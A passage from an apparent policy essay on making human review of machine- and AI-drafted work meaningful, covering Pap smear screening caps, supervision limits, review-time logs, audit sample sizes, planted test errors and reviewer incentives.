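| The fields of view, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

A screener who never looks beyond the machine's selection can therefore get through 200 slides a day. The method is reasonable as a measure of effort, but more suspicious screeners can do fewer slides, because each full review uses up the allowance for two quick ones. Screeners who fully review 20 percent of slides reach the cap after about 143, while those who fully review only 3 percent can do about 189.

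Elsheikh reports that faster screening came mostly from spending less time on the fields and doing fewer full reviews, in one case as few as 3 percent. In two studies, one of them his own, three cytotechnologists gradually increased their speed, and they found fewer abnormalities and missed more above 100 slides a day. Other research by his group, cited in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts*, found that cutting the time per slide from 5 to 3.7 minutes raised false negatives from 3.8 to 7 percent. These studies are small, but all of them found more missed abnormalities at higher speeds.

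According to Elsheikh, most of the misses in earlier studies involved abnormal cells that were visible in at least one field the machine had selected, but that the person looking at the field failed to recognize.

The cap rests on expert opinion, according to Gutierrez. The FDA's approval studies recorded daily totals, not the time spent on each slide. PathologyOutlines lists daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia and 32 in the United Kingdom, and New York's proposed standards allow 80 Pap slides (Wadsworth Center, 2026). The American Society of Cytopathology recommends that a laboratory using these machines average no more than 70 slides a day, counted by the FDA's method, and fully review at least 15 percent of machine-screened slides, or twice its abnormality rate if that is higher. Unlike a lower cap alone, that minimum counters the temptation to skip full reviews.

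### Caps on supervision

Some states limit how many nurse practitioners one doctor may supervise, but Tennessee does not. In the earlier example, a doctor there supervising ten needed 40 hours a month to read the required charts. A cap of four would cut that to 16 hours.

Such a cap is easy to enforce if the state keeps a register of agreements, because nobody has to judge how well a doctor reads a chart. But it only ensures that the doctor could find time to review the charts. A doctor with one nurse practitioner can still ignore every chart, and a matching company can get around the cap by recruiting more doctors who do nothing. The cap also makes supervisors scarcer, which would probably raise fees. A thousand nurse practitioners need at least 100 doctors under a limit of ten, and at least 250 under a limit of four.

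Like the rules on slides, a supervision cap could depend on experience, with lower limits for doctors who supervise new graduates. That would make more sense than counting a nurse in her first month the same as one with 20 years of practice.

### What opening and approval times prove

A log of when someone opened and approved an item shows the longest they could have spent reviewing it in that session. The lawyer who had Bock's file open for four seconds read it for at most four seconds in that session. He could have studied it elsewhere beforehand, as Reddy said he did with the radiology reports he signed in batches, so an investigator has to rule that out.

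A long review time proves much less. A lawyer can open a complaint, go to lunch and approve it an hour later, and the log will show a 60-minute review. A doctor can open 20 refill requests at 9:00 and approve all of them at 9:10, and the log will show ten minutes for each, or 200 minutes of review in ten minutes. An auditor can catch this by adding up the review times and comparing the total with the time that actually passed. Software can also allow only one open item at a time and stop the timer when the mouse is idle, though a signer can keep the timer running by moving the mouse.

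Minimum review times are easy to satisfy without reading. If the approve button becomes active after 60 seconds, a signer can wait and click at 61. Real reading takes longer for difficult items, so the spread of review times is better evidence of reading than the average. Someone who spends 61 seconds on both a one-page renewal and a 40-page file is probably waiting for the button.

A good log also records which documents the signer opened. If nobody opened the only document that could support a claim, that is strong evidence against the signature, but a record that someone opened it does not prove that anyone read it. Hanna's consent order requires a record that the lawyer opened the file, which is therefore more useful for detecting careless review than for proving that a review was careful.

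Most software already collects these times, so the main cost is having someone outside the business examine them. But managers might use the times to make people work faster, as Cigna may have done with its monthly scorecards.

### How many items to audit

An audit sample is a set of approved items that someone else examines again. Suppose a share *q* of the approved items is defective and the auditor draws *n* of them at random. Each draw has a 1 − *q* chance of being sound, so the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one defective item is therefore:

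1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

The formula assumes that the auditor recognizes every defect. If the auditor recognizes only half of them, *q* has to be halved, as in the third row below.

| Defective items | Chance of finding one in 50 | Chance of finding one in 149 | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 29 |
| 2% | 64% | 95% | 149 |
| 2%, but the auditor recognizes only half | 39% | 78% | 299 |
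| 0.5% | 22% | 53% | 598 |

If a cytotechnologist calls 75 slides negative each day, a colleague will re-examine seven or eight of them, or about 150 in a month of 20 working days. If 2 percent of the negative calls are wrong, an attentive colleague has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error that month.

The chance that an audit sample includes a defect depends much more on the number of items sampled than on the percentage. At the 2 percent defect rate, a 10 percent sample of 10,000 approvals has 1,000 items and will almost certainly include a defect. A clinic that approves 100 renewals a month and checks 10 percent of them has less than a 20 percent chance of including one in a month's sample. Small businesses therefore need to audit a larger share or combine several months.

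Auditing 149 items at ten minutes each takes about 25 hours and costs roughly $3,700 at $150 an hour. For a signer who approves 25,000 drafts a year, that is 15 cents a draft. An employer can defeat the audit by choosing the sample itself or correcting the files before the auditor arrives. To prevent this, someone independent should pick the sample, and the software should save a copy of each item at approval.

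Finding a defect does not prove that the signer skipped the review. Suppose 4 percent of drafts are defective and a careful signer catches half of them. About 2 percent of that signer's approvals will be defective, compared with 4 percent for a signer who reads nothing. In a sample of 149 approvals, an auditor would expect about three defects from the careful signer and six from the one who reads nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

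Smear laboratories also have to do audits that start from a bad outcome. When a woman is found to have cancer or a high-grade abnormality, the laboratory must re-examine any negative slides it still has from her previous five years. A prescribing service could similarly review the earlier renewals of any patient who is hospitalized. These audits find serious mistakes efficiently, but they come too late for the patient who prompted them, and the auditor, knowing that something went wrong, may judge the first reader too harshly.

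### Planted test errors

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting an image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. The software records whether the screener reacts, then reveals the test. A hospital could likewise delete an allergy from one in 50 AI-drafted notes and see whether the doctor restores it.

Planted errors are much better than random audits at exposing someone who never reads. A signer who catches half of errors will miss ten in a row less than 0.1 percent of the time, so ten planted errors can separate that signer from one who approves everything. They can also measure how well a careful signer reads, though less precisely. Someone who catches 12 of 20 planted errors may have a true catch rate anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent.

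Several of the experiments on checking used this method, and the share of errors doctors caught varied widely between kinds of document. An employer therefore needs to run the test on its own documents.

Planted errors might also keep people alert, since they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. But raising the error rate in a queue from 0.5 percent to 2.5 percent might not help much, because people in the Wolfe experiment still missed about 16 percent of targets when 10 percent of the images contained one.

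Testing signers with planted errors requires software that stops the ones they miss from reaching a patient or a court. Someone also has to invent realistic errors, because signers may learn to spot clumsy ones. They may also warn one another. An easy test would create false confidence in a review that still misses the AI's actual errors.

### Pay and refusals

Central Pathology's $1 bonus and Done's payments for signed refills both rewarded speed. Paying reviewers for their time removes that incentive but does not guarantee careful work, as the allegations about Cigna's employed doctors suggest. A regulator should also look at who gets bonuses and who loses work.

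Professionals' right to refuse sign-off also needs protection. Cerebral mostly coached reluctant clinicians, whereas Done fired them, and Cerebral's prescribing rate fell despite the company's targets. This is only suggestive, because the companies differed in other ways. Refusing also has little effect if the business can quietly send the item to someone more agreeable. The next reviewer should see the first one's refusal and the reasons for it, and the log should record who overruled whom.

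A cytotechnologist who can't interpret a Pap smear slide must report it as unsatisfactory, and the woman can have another test. A review queue should likewise have a button for "not enough information," because offering only "approve" and "reject" pushes the signer to guess when the file is missing something.

### Access, fast readers and careless auditors

*Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992) describes opponents' argument that the 1988 law would make Pap tests more expensive and keep vulnerable women from getting them. In 1990, the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* reported that a federal limit, then 80 slides, had increased demand for cytotechnologists during a shortage, and that their salaries had risen sharply from about $20,000.

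Elsheikh put the number of American Pap tests at 65 million a year. If every slide counted as one, a limit of 100 slides a day would require at least 2,600 full-time screeners, and the British limit of 32 would require more than 8,000. A very low cap could therefore leave women waiting for results or without a test. But some laboratories had charged as little as $1 per smear to win orders for other tests. At the old salaries, five minutes of a cytotechnologist's time cost about 80 cents, which left about 20 cents for the rest of the work. Some of the cheap tests that a cap would eliminate were probably not worth having.

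Fast, skilled readers can fairly object to a minimum time for each item. A daily cap suits them better because they can finish easy slides quickly and spend longer on hard ones. The FDA's Gutierrez also outlined a system that would count slides according to each cytotechnologist's recent speed. That would help able readers, but it would also give people who rush a larger allowance unless it accounted for accuracy. The existing rule's personal limits do account for accuracy, although even an excellent reader can't exceed 100 slides by hand.

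Audits can become nominal too, because the second reader also has a queue and expects to find few errors in items that someone has already passed. The 10 percent re-examination at least counts towards the second reader's daily limit, so a laboratory can't give it to someone who has already done a full day's screening. Planted errors can test auditors as well as signers. Federal inspectors added a check independent of the laboratories' own staff when they re-read hundreds of slides in Indianapolis and Lancaster.

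### When AI drafts every item

AI can produce drafts faster than any signer can read them, so a cap helps keep the workload humanly possible. The cap should depend on how long a proper review takes, which an employer can measure by timing reviewers who are good at catching planted errors. Assuming without measurement that an AI draft takes half the time to review would repeat the weakness of the half-slide rule.

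Smear screening is already moving in this direction. In *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied a Dallas laboratory that adopted Genius, an AI system that shows a gallery of selected cells. The average daily caseload per cytotechnologist rose from 74.5 to 94.7, and two people averaged more than 120. CMS allows higher limits for some devices that show only part of a slide. The laboratory reported slightly more abnormal results than before, which is reassuring, but the study did not measure how many abnormal cases it missed. One of the authors works for Hologic, which makes Genius.

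The laboratory does its quality control re-examinations on the glass slides, under a microscope. An auditor who sees only the AI's selection can't find what the AI left out. The equivalent of the slide is the recording of the visit for a visit note, and the account documents for a debt collection suit.

Random audits work well for measuring how often an AI system makes fairly common mistakes. Doctronic's doctors will eventually read only a sample of its renewals, and 5 percent of 7,200 approvals a month would be 360 files. If one renewal in 200 is defective and the doctors recognize the defects, they have about an 84 percent chance of finding at least one that month. For a mistake that affects one renewal in 10,000, the chance is under 4 percent. A company has to look for such rare mistakes by testing the AI on difficult invented cases. When it finds a mistake, it can search its logs for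 every patient with the same combination of drugs as the invented case.

Planted errors probably suit this work best, because software can easily insert them into a review queue and they measure the signer's own contribution. If a hospital finds that its doctors catch only a quarter of the omissions planted in AI-drafted notes, slowing the doctors down may help a little. A second program that compares each note with the recording might help more. The hospital can test that program with planted omissions too.
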